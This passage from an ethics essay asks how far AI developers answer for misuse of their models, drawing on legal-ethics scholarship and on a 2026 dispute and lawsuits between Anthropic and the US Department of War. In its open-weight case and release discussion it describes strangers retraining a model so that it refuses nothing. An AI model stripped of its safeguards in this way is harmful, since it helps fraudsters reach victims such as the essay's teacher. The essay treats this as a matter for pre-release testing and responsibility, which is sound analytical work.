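Rules like the one about the fourth strike do not cancel a player's other obligations either. Luban (2008), in *The Inevitability of Conscience*, borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, in which a batter in a casual game hits a home run through a neighbour's window. The hit counts as a home run under the rules of baseball, but he still has to pay for the window. Applbaum then imagines a game called acidball, which is baseball with an extra rule that the other rules cancel the player's duty to pay. Players obviously cannot give themselves such a rule, and Luban thinks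 that professions can't either.

William Whewell wrote in 1844 that a man's character as a moral agent is something "he cannot put off, by putting on any professional character" (quoted in Luban, 2007, *The adversary system excuse*). Many practising lawyers seem to agree, at least in small matters. Luban (2020), in *Fiduciary Legal Ethics, Zeal, and Moral Activism*, notes that many refrain from reading hidden data an opponent sent by mistake, or from exploiting a clerical error in a document, even though their clients might gain from it.

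Rawls's distinction is most useful to someone who works within an established practice, with known rules that other people rely on. Frontier developers have few such rules. They largely decide for themselves what to train, what to test for and when to release a model, which makes them more like Rawls's legislator than his judge. For the same reason, Wasserman's objection has less force against them. A developer's decision about how a model answers can affect everybody who uses it, while a single lawyer's silence barely affects the courts.

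### How developers differ from lawyers

A lawyer often carries out a plan her client already has, using courts and statutes that other people created. A developer makes the tool itself. It chooses how to train the model, how the model should respond when asked to write a letter from a bank, and whether to test such requests before release. The fraud was the man's own idea, but the letters were so well written because of the developer's work.

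The developer also makes money from the model. That isn't wrong, but it means the developer can afford some precautions. It also gives the developer a motive to underestimate the risks, because it keeps the profits while people like the teacher bear the losses.

Anyone who has used email could have predicted that some people would use a writing tool for fraud, even though nobody at the developer could have predicted this man or this teacher. That general knowledge is reason enough for the developer to think about precautions in advance, but it does not make the developer an accomplice of each fraudster or justify treating every customer as a suspect.

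Some precautions take fairly little time and money. The developer can try a few hundred fraudulent requests before release and tell deployers which ones worked, or ask a deployer what its product is for. Other precautions have serious drawbacks, such as a filter that also blocks real banks. The case for ordinary morality holds even if only some precautions are easy, because a developer that skipped those has to explain why the time and money saved were worth the risk to other people.

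Many of those other people never agreed to take the risk. The user and the deployer accepted the developer's terms and got something in return, but nobody asked the teacher, and she got nothing.

The teacher was also more exposed than most people whom lawyers harm. According to Edmundson, Simon thinks a lawyer should consider how likely others in the legal system are to correct any wrong she causes. She can fight harder when the other side has a good lawyer and the judge is paying attention than when it has neither. The teacher read her letter alone, and nobody was going to correct anything unless her bank happened to query the payment.

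### Foreseeable use in war

In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) discuss companies that build AI for civilian purposes and then find that armies, militias or propagandists are using it. They base their whole argument on foreseeability, holding that a developer bears some initial responsibility for any use it could reasonably have foreseen, even if it did not intend or think about that use.

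Trusilo and Danks explain the idea with two examples. A man who throws a rock at someone's head cannot escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. But suppose a villain has built a machine that kills a random person if you ever take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you set it off without knowing it exists, you would not be to blame for the death.

Military use of civilian AI is fairly foreseeable, because there have been so many examples. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, demonstrated a battlefield assistant that suggested courses of action. It ran on an adapted version of an open-source language model from EleutherAI, which had apparently not designed the model for war. Ukraine has used Clearview's commercial face-recognition software to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company used their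 own model to design 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours.

Trusilo and Danks anticipate the objection that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for what people do with hammers. They reply that AI is different because it improves so many other technologies. For example, civilian aviation technology can help a missile fly, but AI can also help design the missile and choose its target.

That shows AI can do more damage than a hammer, but not that the damage is easier to foresee. Hammer manufacturers know that people sometimes hit each other with hammers. And if nearly every civilian model has foreseeable military uses, as Trusilo and Danks believe, we cannot use foreseeability to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Some of those uses, such as identifying dead soldiers, are also hard to object to.

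Trusilo and Danks think that a developer can reduce its responsibility, or even remove it, by taking steps to make the harm less likely. Before release, they say, it should have both amateurs and experts try to use the model for military purposes. For instance, college students might plan an operation with the model's help, and the developer would compare their results with those of experienced commanders to see how much the model adds to an amateur's abilities.

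The developer should also watermark the model's parameters, so that investigators who capture a weapon or a planning system can find out whose model it contains. It should monitor its model for conflict-related use, and governments should set up a system for reporting what developers find.

The testing proposal is the most convincing of these, because a developer can test alone and without intruding on anyone. When Trusilo and Danks wrote, they knew of no watermark of the kind they wanted, and it would help only once investigators had the system. They reject privacy objections to monitoring on the grounds that companies already make money from their users' data. That is a poor argument, because the existing intrusion does not justify adding another.

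### Harm from many harmless acts

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi considers harms that, unlike fraud, may involve nobody who knows they are doing wrong. These harms arise in networks of people, companies and programs in which each action is morally neutral but the combined result is bad.

Suppose, for example, thousands of honest businesses start sending their customers polite, fluent messages written by the same few models. After a few years, most real messages look alike, and people like the teacher can no longer tell a real one from a fake by its style. Fraud has become easier, although none of the messages hurt anyone and none of the businesses did anything wrong.

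Floridi proposes that everyone in a network who helped cause an outcome should by default be responsible for all of it, whatever they intended, unless there is a good reason to excuse them. He takes the idea partly from strict liability. This rule would give everyone in the network a reason to improve it.

Floridi's account does not require fault, so it can't show that a developer deserves blame. It is more helpful for deciding who should put things right. A developer whose model writes a large share of a country's business letters is in a much better position to help than any single business, and it could not refuse just because its own part was harmless.

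### What ordinary morality asks of a supplier

An obvious objection is that this asks too much. Anyone who sells something useful can foresee that a few customers will misuse it. If foreseeing misuse made the seller a wrongdoer, it would be wrong to sell kitchen knives, cars or telephones.

Ordinary morality has never been that strict. A shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives does not question her customers, and nobody blames her if one of the thousands of knives she has sold is used in a murder. But people do expect her to refuse to sell to small children or to a man shouting threats against his brother, and to warn her customers if she learns that the blades come loose. They would think very badly of her if she said that her job was selling knives and the brother was not her concern.

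These expectations exist because some people behave badly. Luban cites the philosopher Annette Baier, who points out that "do not steal" might be enough in a world where everyone obeyed it. Because some people do steal, we also need norms for punishing thieves, comforting their victims and raising children who are less likely to steal. Similarly, a developer that knows some of its users will be fraudsters needs to do more than avoid committing fraud itself.

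Ross's list of duties, which Wu uses to defend lawyers, gives a developer reasons both for and against releasing a model. The duty to avoid harm counts against releasing one that will help fraudsters, but the duty to do good counts in favour, because the same model helps many people who find writing difficult. If the developer has promised deployers that it tests for fraud, it should keep that promise. If its own carelessness contributed to the teacher's loss, it should help to put that right. Knowing that some people will misuse a model is therefore not enough to settle whether the developer may sell it.

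Spaulding objects that ordinary morality is too vague and too disputed to guide professionals. Luban replies that morality is complicated because life is complicated, and describes his own four steps as only a schema. Developers will face hard cases, especially where a precaution would prevent some harm but hinder honest users. But many cases are not hard. A developer should look for serious dangers before release, take precautions whose burdens are small compared with the harm they are likely to prevent, and be honest about the dangers that remain. If a model is likely to do much more harm than good even with those precautions, the developer should not release it.

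Ordinary morality does not require a developer to guarantee that nobody will be hurt, or to refuse every request that a criminal might also make. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and we expect drivers to be careful rather than stay at home. A developer also does not have to act on every moral opinion its staff hold, because ordinary morality includes respecting other people's choices.

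So a developer without a special exemption could still let its model draft the landlord's notice to the teacher. The landlord could easily have found a template elsewhere, the teacher can challenge the notice if it is invalid, and reasonable people disagree about whether the landlord is doing anything wrong. Anyone who helped him could give the same reasons. But the developer could not say that the effect on the teacher was none of its business.

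## The case for responsibility that varies with control, knowledge and choice of customer

People who favour graded responsibility think a developer's duties depend on its control, its knowledge and its choice of customers. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives owes a customer's brother nothing in particular until she hears the customer threaten him. Her job hasn't changed, but she now knows about the threat and can still refuse the sale.

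The other two positions give some weight to control, knowledge and choice of customer, but on this view these factors determine most of what a developer owes. A developer with little control therefore has significantly less responsibility, and one with a lot of control can't use its role as an excuse.

### Freedman on choosing clients

In 1993 the legal scholar Monroe Freedman publicly challenged the lawyer Michael Tigar to justify representing John Demjanjuk, whom the authorities accused of being the concentration camp guard "Ivan the Terrible". Years earlier, Ralph Nader had led protests against a Washington law firm for representing General Motors in environmental litigation.

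The challenge is consistent with Freedman's strong defence of zealous advocacy. On Wendel's account, Freedman held that choosing a client is a moral decision that a lawyer should be ready to justify to others, but that once she has accepted the client, nobody should criticise her on moral grounds for using unsavoury but lawful tactics. He reasoned that clients have to be able to confide in their lawyer without fearing that she will report them, and that the adversary system protects people's dignity and helps courts find the truth.

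Wendel objects that Freedman judges a lawyer's choice of client by ordinary morality but excuses a harsh cross-examination because of the good that the legal system does. Wendel argues that whichever standard applies to one should apply to the other.

Freedman's defenders could reply that accepting a client changes the situation. Before a lawyer accepts him, the client can usually find another. Afterwards he has told her his secrets and depends on her, so she would hurt him if she then held back in representing him. This would not satisfy Wendel, who objects to moral refusals even when other lawyers are available, but it explains why someone might have more to answer for in choosing a client than in serving him.

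Freedman's point about answering for the choice of client applies well to developers. A developer that signs a contract with a deployer has chosen that deployer, and people can fairly ask why. His point about loyalty to clients applies poorly, because a developer can usually stop supplying a customer without leaving them to face a prosecutor alone, so its customers have a much weaker claim to its continued loyalty. A developer does not choose most of its users individually, but it does choose the rule about who can sign up, and it can answer for that rule.

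### The cab-rank rule

An English barrister can answer Freedman that the cab-rank rule made her take the case. In the rule's classic defence, Thomas Erskine, who represented Tom Paine against a charge of seditious libel, said that the liberties of England would end once an advocate could decide whether to stand between the Crown and the accused. A judge in the House of Lords later argued, more practically, that if barristers could choose their clients, people might think less of one who chose an unpopular client, and such clients might then struggle to find a barrister.

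Wendel doubts that this happens much, since surveys show people complaining about lawyers' greed, dishonesty and frivolous lawsuits rather than about their clients. When Wendel described the rule in 2006, a barrister could decline a case if she was too busy, lacked the competence, had a conflict of interest or would not get paid. Barristers' clerks also steered cases towards particular barristers, and the rule did not cover solicitors.

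A barrister's excuse therefore weakens the more choice she has over her clients. It is strong if she took the next client in the queue, and weak if her clerk quietly turned away everybody she disliked. The same goes for developers. A developer that hand-picked a deployer has no excuse of this kind. One that sells to anybody with a bank card has a partial excuse, because it did not choose this particular customer, but nobody forced it to sell to everyone.

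### Simon's contextual view

In *Ethical Discretion in Lawyering*, William Simon (1988) argued that lawyers should use judgment in deciding how to serve a client as well as whether to take one. He thought a lawyer should weigh the merits of a client's claims against those of his opponents and of other people she could represent, and consider how reliable the usual legal procedures are for the problem at hand. Levine's *Taking Ethical Discretion Seriously* quotes the maxim of Simon's later book, that a lawyer should do whatever seems likely to promote justice in the circumstances of the case.

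By "justice" Simon means legal merit, so the lawyer is drawing on the law's values, not her private morals. His lecture *Thinking Like a Lawyer – About Ethics* (2000) explains this with a story in which an old schoolmate called Clyde Barrow asks you to drive the getaway car for a bank robbery. Clyde says he has nobody else, the bank is rich and powerful, and you have no business imposing your values on him. Lawyers say much the same about their clients. For Simon, the difference is that lawyers protect people's rights, and Clyde has no right to the bank's money.

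*Authoritarian Legal Ethics*, Simon's review of Wendel, gives a harder example. A man on trial for robbery has told his lawyer that he was at the scene. A witness is about to testify truthfully that he was there, but the witness once committed perjury, and no rule stops the lawyer from using that to discredit him. Simon thinks she normally should not, because she would be misleading the court about something she knows to be true. In the lecture, he allows a possible exception where the client was at the scene but is innocent, and the rest of the evidence would otherwise mislead the court.

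Simon's approach can lead lawyers to depart far from the rules. He imagines a county in the 1970s where a prosecutor uses an old law against sex outside marriage to charge a few poor, pregnant women of colour. One of them is guilty under the statute, and only perjury is likely to save her. Simon thinks presenting the perjury might be her lawyer's most faithful course to the law as a whole. Wendel fears this kind of reasoning, and the two also disagree about Daniel Bibb, a prosecutor who helped the defence because he thought the defendants were innocent.

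A developer can use Simon's question about procedures without going so far. It can mostly leave the merits of the landlord's notice to a judge, but it has more reason to act against fake bank warnings itself, because no court would see them in time. Simon's idea of legal merit is less useful, because a developer, unlike a lawyer, has very few statutes or past cases to consult.

### Grading by features of the software

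In *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, the computer ethicists Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019) start from Floridi's account of networks in which many people contribute to a harm. Floridi treats the tools those people used as fixed history, so no responsibility passes back to the toolmakers. Wolf and colleagues accept this for some software but think that for other software, responsibility should pass back to the toolmakers.

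They compare the first kind to painting supplies. Nobody praises a paint company when a customer paints a "Welcome Home" sign, or blames it when a customer paints a racist threat. But if one of its spray paints turned out to be ideal for large-scale graffiti and the company did nothing to discourage that use, it would bear some responsibility.

Wolf and colleagues identify five features that help decide which treatment suits a piece of software. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf applied them to AI in a 2023 revision, *When AI Moves Downstream*.

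| Feature | Developer answers for less | Developer answers for more | AI in the 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware | Close, like a printer driver | Far, like Facebook's tools for outside programmers | Not relevant |
| Risk | Low, like a program that sorts a list | High, like a program that keeps learning after release | More |
| Sensitivity of the data | Low, like a calculator | High, like face recognition | More |
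| Control over or knowledge of future users | A known, limited group | Anyone who finds it | More |
| Purpose | General | Special | Less |

All five features concern the software and its release, not what somebody later did with it. A developer can therefore apply them in advance, and two developers who made the same decisions get the same assessment even if only one was unlucky in its users. But the fake bank warning and the landlord's notice may come from the same model, in which case the features are identical for both. They indicate how closely to examine a developer's conduct, but don't settle how to judge it.

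Having control creates duties, and someone who uses it well has less to answer for afterwards. The row on control is therefore consistent with graded responsibility, even though Wolf and colleagues think that in some cases more control means *less* responsibility. Their example is a professor who writes a program to show cybersecurity students how a recent attack worked. She has less to answer for if she takes care that only the class gets it than if she carelessly posts it on an open website. In both cases she could limit who got the program and so had a duty to be careful, but she fulfilled that duty only in the first.

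Knowledge of users needs the same care, because it can reassure a developer that its customers are security students or reveal that one of them is a thief. Wolf and colleagues say that Facebook should have known much more about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that misused its data, before trusting it with such sensitive material.

The "purpose" row is the least convincing for frontier models. Wolf and colleagues point out that knowing an app uses a touch-screen driver tells you almost nothing about the app's dangers. A frontier model is also general-purpose, but it writes the fraudulent letter itself, and its developer decided how it would respond to such requests. For large language models, Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that responsibility should reach the developers, who chose the training data.

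They also accept that the choice between two treatments may be too simple. They take the idea of "vicarious responsibility" from the philosopher Goetze, who compares it to what parents feel when their child hurts somebody. A developer may rightly feel ashamed of a harm and owe an account of it without being to blame. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that developers of learning systems are more directly responsible if they failed to look for problems and reduce the risks before release.

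### Who should carry the burden

Besides what a developer must answer for, there is the related question of who should work to prevent future harm. People have debated that question for decades in connection with climate change. In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) take five principles from that debate (effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability) and apply them to the task of steering AI in a good direction. They set aside the question of whom to blame when a machine goes wrong.

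Desert includes the idea that whoever made a mess should clean it up. Persson and Hedlund extend it to messes that have not happened yet, so that those who create risks, or potential benefits, take on more responsibility. This would include companies, governments and people who work with AI.

Ability limits all the other principles, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But people can become more able, and Persson and Hedlund think we sometimes have a duty to do so, or to help others do so. They add that responsibility has to come with influence. It would be absurd for an organisation to make its board responsible for the finances but forbid it to make any decisions about them. If the most able companies get the most responsibility, they will also gain influence, which is a problem for anyone who thinks a handful of developers already has too much.

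Benefit, which is not one of the five, matters in the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies her work to AI. Writing about sweatshops, Young argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust arrangement or benefits from it shares responsibility for changing it, including shoppers and even the workers, though to different degrees depending on their position and power. A developer that earns money whenever somebody uses its model would have a large share, while the honest businesses that get cheap letters would have a small one.

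These principles can assign responsibility to different parties. The teacher's bank may be best placed to stop a suspicious payment, although it did nothing to create the fraud. The developer contributed to the risk and made money from it, but never sees the payment. A sensible division would have the party best able to prevent the harm act, while those who contributed to the risk and profited from it bear the cost. For example, the bank would check unusual transfers, and the developer would pay its own staff to study fraudulent requests and tell banks what to look for.

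### Three cases

Suppose the fraudster asks the developer's own chatbot for forty versions of the same bank's security warning, each addressed to a different pensioner. The developer wrote the sign-up rules, runs the model and can close his account, and he deals with it directly rather than through another company. It does not have to read every conversation. But if ordinary software would have detected forty near-identical warnings and the developer never looked, it should answer for that failure, and more so if the bank had already sent it copies of similar letters.

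Suppose a firm supplying software to banks wants a customised model that will write security warnings without refusing. The developer checks the firm's records, asks about its customers and gets a written promise that it will sell only to licensed banks. Two years later, a salesman at the firm lets the fraudster sign up in the name of a bank that does not exist. The firm could easily have checked the licence, and the developer was entitled to rely on its promise. The developer still answers for how well it vetted the firm and for removing a safeguard at its request. If real banks complained and the developer ignored them, its share of the responsibility would grow. The vetting was worth doing because it let honest banks have a tool they could not have had under a stricter rule.

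In the third case, the developer publishes an open-weight model. A stranger retrains it so that it no longer refuses anything and puts the altered copy online. The fraudster runs that copy on his own computer. The developer cannot see the letters, close an account or get the model back. It chose neither the stranger nor the fraudster. If we consider only its control and knowledge on the day of the fraud, it owes the teacher almost nothing.

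### Giving up control

That result suggests a serious objection to graded responsibility. If duties follow control, a developer can escape them by giving up control. A company that monitors for fraud would also take on duties that it could avoid by not monitoring.

The sea captain in Hart's example may have been too drunk to steer when he lost his ship, but that does not excuse him, because he was sober when he started drinking. A developer that releases a model irreversibly likewise had complete control before the release. It could have known that strangers would remove the safeguards and that it could never take the model back. It therefore has to answer for the release as it would for any other choice.

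Grodzinsky and colleagues agree that open-source developers' lack of control increases their responsibility, even if they have done nothing else wrong. They discuss Widder and colleagues' interviews with people working on open-source deepfake software. Some interviewees said that their licence prevented them from controlling what others did with the software, but the project had chosen that licence. Others said that if they stopped, somebody else would build the same thing. That may sometimes be true, and it would reduce their marginal contribution, but they would need evidence. It is also a poor excuse for whoever publishes a new capability first.

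Losing control of a model makes the decision to release it more serious, because the developer will have no chance to correct a mistake, but it doesn't necessarily make the developer more responsible for every later fraud. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can accept some uncertainty and fix problems as they appear. Before publishing the weights, a developer should have its own staff try to remove the safeguards and see what the model will then do. It could also offer the model through its own interface for some months to learn how people misuse it.

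The developer may have good reasons to publish the model. If the altered model writes no better fake bank warnings than models anyone can already download, publication adds little to fraud. It also lets researchers examine the model and people use it without asking a few companies for permission. If the altered model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, those benefits would probably not justify publication.

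Wolf and colleagues think that responsibility tends to decrease as the chain from developer to user gets longer, because the first developer finds it harder to predict who will use the software and how. This argument depends on the difficulty of prediction, so it does little to excuse a developer who can predict what will happen next. For example, a developer that publishes its model's weights should expect someone to remove the safeguards.

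Persson and Hedlund point out that ability can grow, so we should ask what a developer could reasonably have known and controlled, not only what it did know and control. By that standard, a company would not escape responsibility just by choosing not to monitor how its models are used. Users have a claim to privacy, which limits how much monitoring is reasonable. A developer that declines to store conversations for that reason should rely more on other precautions, such as testing the model more thoroughly before release.

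### Whether grading is too vague

A developer's staff could accept all of this and still not know what to do, because no formula exists for combining control, knowledge and choice of customer. Wolf and colleagues say their five features are not a checklist.

Simon's view of lawyers attracted the same complaint. Levine reports that several scholars found its guidance too thin, though he thinks Simon's worked examples largely address the concern. Simon had said that lawyers who are short of time will fall back on presumptions about broad types of situation. Luban, one of the critics, objected that Simon never explained how to work out what those presumptions should be.

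In his lecture, Simon replies that lawyers already work under vague standards. A court hearing a malpractice claim asks whether the lawyer took reasonable care, and treats a broken rule only as evidence that she did not. Lawyers also charge clients high fees for advice on complying with fraud laws that are no more precise. To make a standard more definite, Simon recommends rebuttable presumptions, which are rules that people follow unless the circumstances make them inappropriate, and illustrative cases, which people follow when their own case is similar in the ways that matter.

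Developers could use both presumptions and illustrations. They might presume that an ordinary user's purpose is his own business unless his requests suggest serious harm, and that nobody should publish a model's weights before testing the model with its safeguards removed. The three fraud cases could serve as illustrations. At first the presumptions would be partly guesswork, because developers have had only a few years to develop them, while judges have had centuries to work out what counts as fraud or reasonable care.

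Simon's own account of rigid rules raises a more awkward problem. He says we mostly keep them for questions we do not care much about and for people we do not trust, such as the police, who must read suspects their rights. A developer that decides the extent of its own duties stands to make money from a lenient answer. Anyone who doubts that developers will judge themselves honestly therefore has a reason to want fixed rules, at least where a mistake could kill many people, and to leave the rest to judgment.

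Levine's proposal would make the remaining judgment easier to check. He would require lawyers to deliberate about hard ethical choices in a way that they can justify, without dictating the answer. A developer could do the same by writing down, before each release, who will be able to get the model, what control it will keep, what its tests found and why it thinks the release is acceptable. The developer might still decide badly, but if the teacher later asked why the model was so good at imitating her bank, somebody could compare the developer's explanation with what it wrote at the time.

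## Whether it is enough that a use is lawful

A lawyer who helps a landlord evict a tenant by lawful means can say that the courts need lawyers who will do that. A developer whose model drafted the eviction notice might want to say only that the notice was lawful. The strength of that answer depends on whether some institution justifies the developer's role as the courts justify the lawyer's. Once the developer has named that institution, Luban's four steps can test the justification, going from a good institution to a role, then to an obligation, then to the act.

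### Three institutions a developer might name

The market is the obvious candidate, since developers are companies that sell products. Markets do a great deal of good by getting useful things to people at prices they can afford, and they need suppliers to do it. Some conduct that would be cruel elsewhere is excusable in a market. If a developer cuts its prices and a small rival goes bankrupt, the rival's founder may lose all her savings, yet few people would say the developer had wronged her. Competition works only if companies may take each other's customers, so the argument passes all four steps in this case.

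The argument fails at the third step if the developer uses it to excuse what its customers do. Markets can work even when sellers take an interest in their buyers' plans, as banks do when they check who their customers are and pharmacists do when they ask for prescriptions. The needs of the market can justify not investigating every small business that uses a letter-writing assistant, because nobody could sell a cheap product that way, but they don't justify ignoring a warning that one of those businesses is writing fake letters from banks.

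A developer that wants to defend every lawful use would do better to appeal to democratic law. Democratic law lets people who disagree live under rules they had some chance to influence, which is why Wendel thinks lawyers should respect it. It may also depend on AI developers, since some people have no other legal help they can afford. A developer therefore has something close to the lawyer's excuse when its model explains the law to the landlord or the teacher.

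But democratic law does not seem to depend on developers helping with everything that legislators have not banned. Printers, builders and caterers turn down lawful jobs without undermining the legal system. Luban pointed out that some wrongs stay lawful because a ban would be impractical. Others stay lawful because nobody has thought about them yet. A developer can reasonably defer to legislators who have considered a use and decided to allow it, but if the use only became practical last year and they have never discussed it, there is no decision to defer to.

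A developer that publishes its model's weights would most naturally defend itself by appealing to open science. Science does good, it needs people who publish, and they have to reveal enough for others to check and build on their work. This defence could excuse publishing a better way of training models to write, even if fraudsters later benefited, or publishing the weights of a model no more dangerous than those already available. It runs into difficulty at the fourth step when the model is much more capable than anything people can already download. Other scientists can check most claims about such a model by studying it on the developer's own computers, so the duty to be open does not usually require giving everyone the model permanently. The defence is also weak for a developer that publishes weights but keeps its training data and methods secret.

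### What lawyers have and developers lack

Courts can put up with one-sided lawyers because other people are there to limit the damage. Developers mostly work without the arrangements that make this possible:

- A lawyer has an opponent in the same proceeding. If the landlord's lawyer exaggerates, the teacher's lawyer can say so. Nobody reads a model's drafts on behalf of the person who will receive them.
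- A judge hears both sides and decides. When a model produces a letter, the user can send it a minute later.
- A lawyer needs a licence and can lose it. Nobody has to pass an examination to run a company that trains frontier models.
- A lawyer has to follow professional rules that somebody else enforces. A developer may publish strict principles, but it wrote them and can usually change them.

"It was lawful" is still a fairly good answer in the landlord's case, because a judge can examine the notice no matter who drafted it, but it would be a much worse answer for a use that no court will ever examine.

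Regulation could supply some of what is missing. A regulator that can inspect models, order changes and fine developers performs some of the functions of a professional body. Outside evaluators can look for dangers that a developer has overlooked or would rather not find. Neither fully replaces an opponent or a judge, because both examine the model in general, not what one customer is about to do to somebody else. They may also have no authority where the stakes are highest. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

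Military customers check their suppliers. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, describes the US Department of Defense's checks on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.) Officials vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. The department and outside cloud companies also tested each new model before approving it for use. The department learns from these checks whether a model is secure and does its job, but nobody involved represents the people against whom the department might use it.

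### The demand for all lawful uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, these two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model.

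In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

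Relations worsened that winter after an Anthropic executive asked a military contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the question made the department doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic thought there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to that use.

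Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

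Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He gave different reasons for the two exceptions.

Amodei argued that the law on surveillance has not caught up with what AI can do. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own, but AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He wrote that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, this is only because the law is out of date.

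Amodei's main argument on weapons was that today's frontier models are too unreliable to use in fully autonomous ones, which select and attack targets with no human involved, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but it had not accepted.

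In the statement, Amodei also conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose contractors who share its views. He offered to help it move to another supplier.

### The terms other developers accepted

*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so any company that signed after it presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI may have got something in return. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei reportedly dismissed a "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

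If so, OpenAI let the department decide which uses were acceptable and relied on technical safeguards against some of the dangers. That position is coherent because a technical safeguard can work even if nobody reads the contract, whereas Anthropic could neither enforce its own limits nor check whether the department was following them. How well OpenAI's approach protects people depends on what the safeguards block and whether the department can have them removed.

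### The designation and the lawsuits

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and said he thought they were "very close".

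Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two statutes. The California court suspended the measures later that month, but the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to do so in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit thought keeping judges out of military purchasing during a war mattered more than one company's financial losses.

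Both courts then ruled on the merits. The California court found for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit found for the department, two to one, on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, passed after Congress grew worried about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
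| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Covert acts such as sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract | Manipulating how a product works, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a term the department thought essential |
| Chance to respond | The government owed Anthropic one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
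| Result | Court set the designation aside | Exclusion from the department's supply chain stands |

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute. But the two courts drew different conclusions about the government's motive from the same events. The California judge, Rita Lin, pointed out that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the department praised its work, and that talk of a supply-chain risk began only after the argument became public. The appeals court majority thought Anthropic's refusal was enough to explain the government's actions.

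The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The D.C. Circuit's majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the statute concerns a company's conduct rather than its motives.

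Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 statute was about subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported it, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted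 that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was likely to appeal against the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The department started moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Constantin reported that it had moved 90% of that work by 10 September, and it expected to move the rest by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

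### The argument for the department

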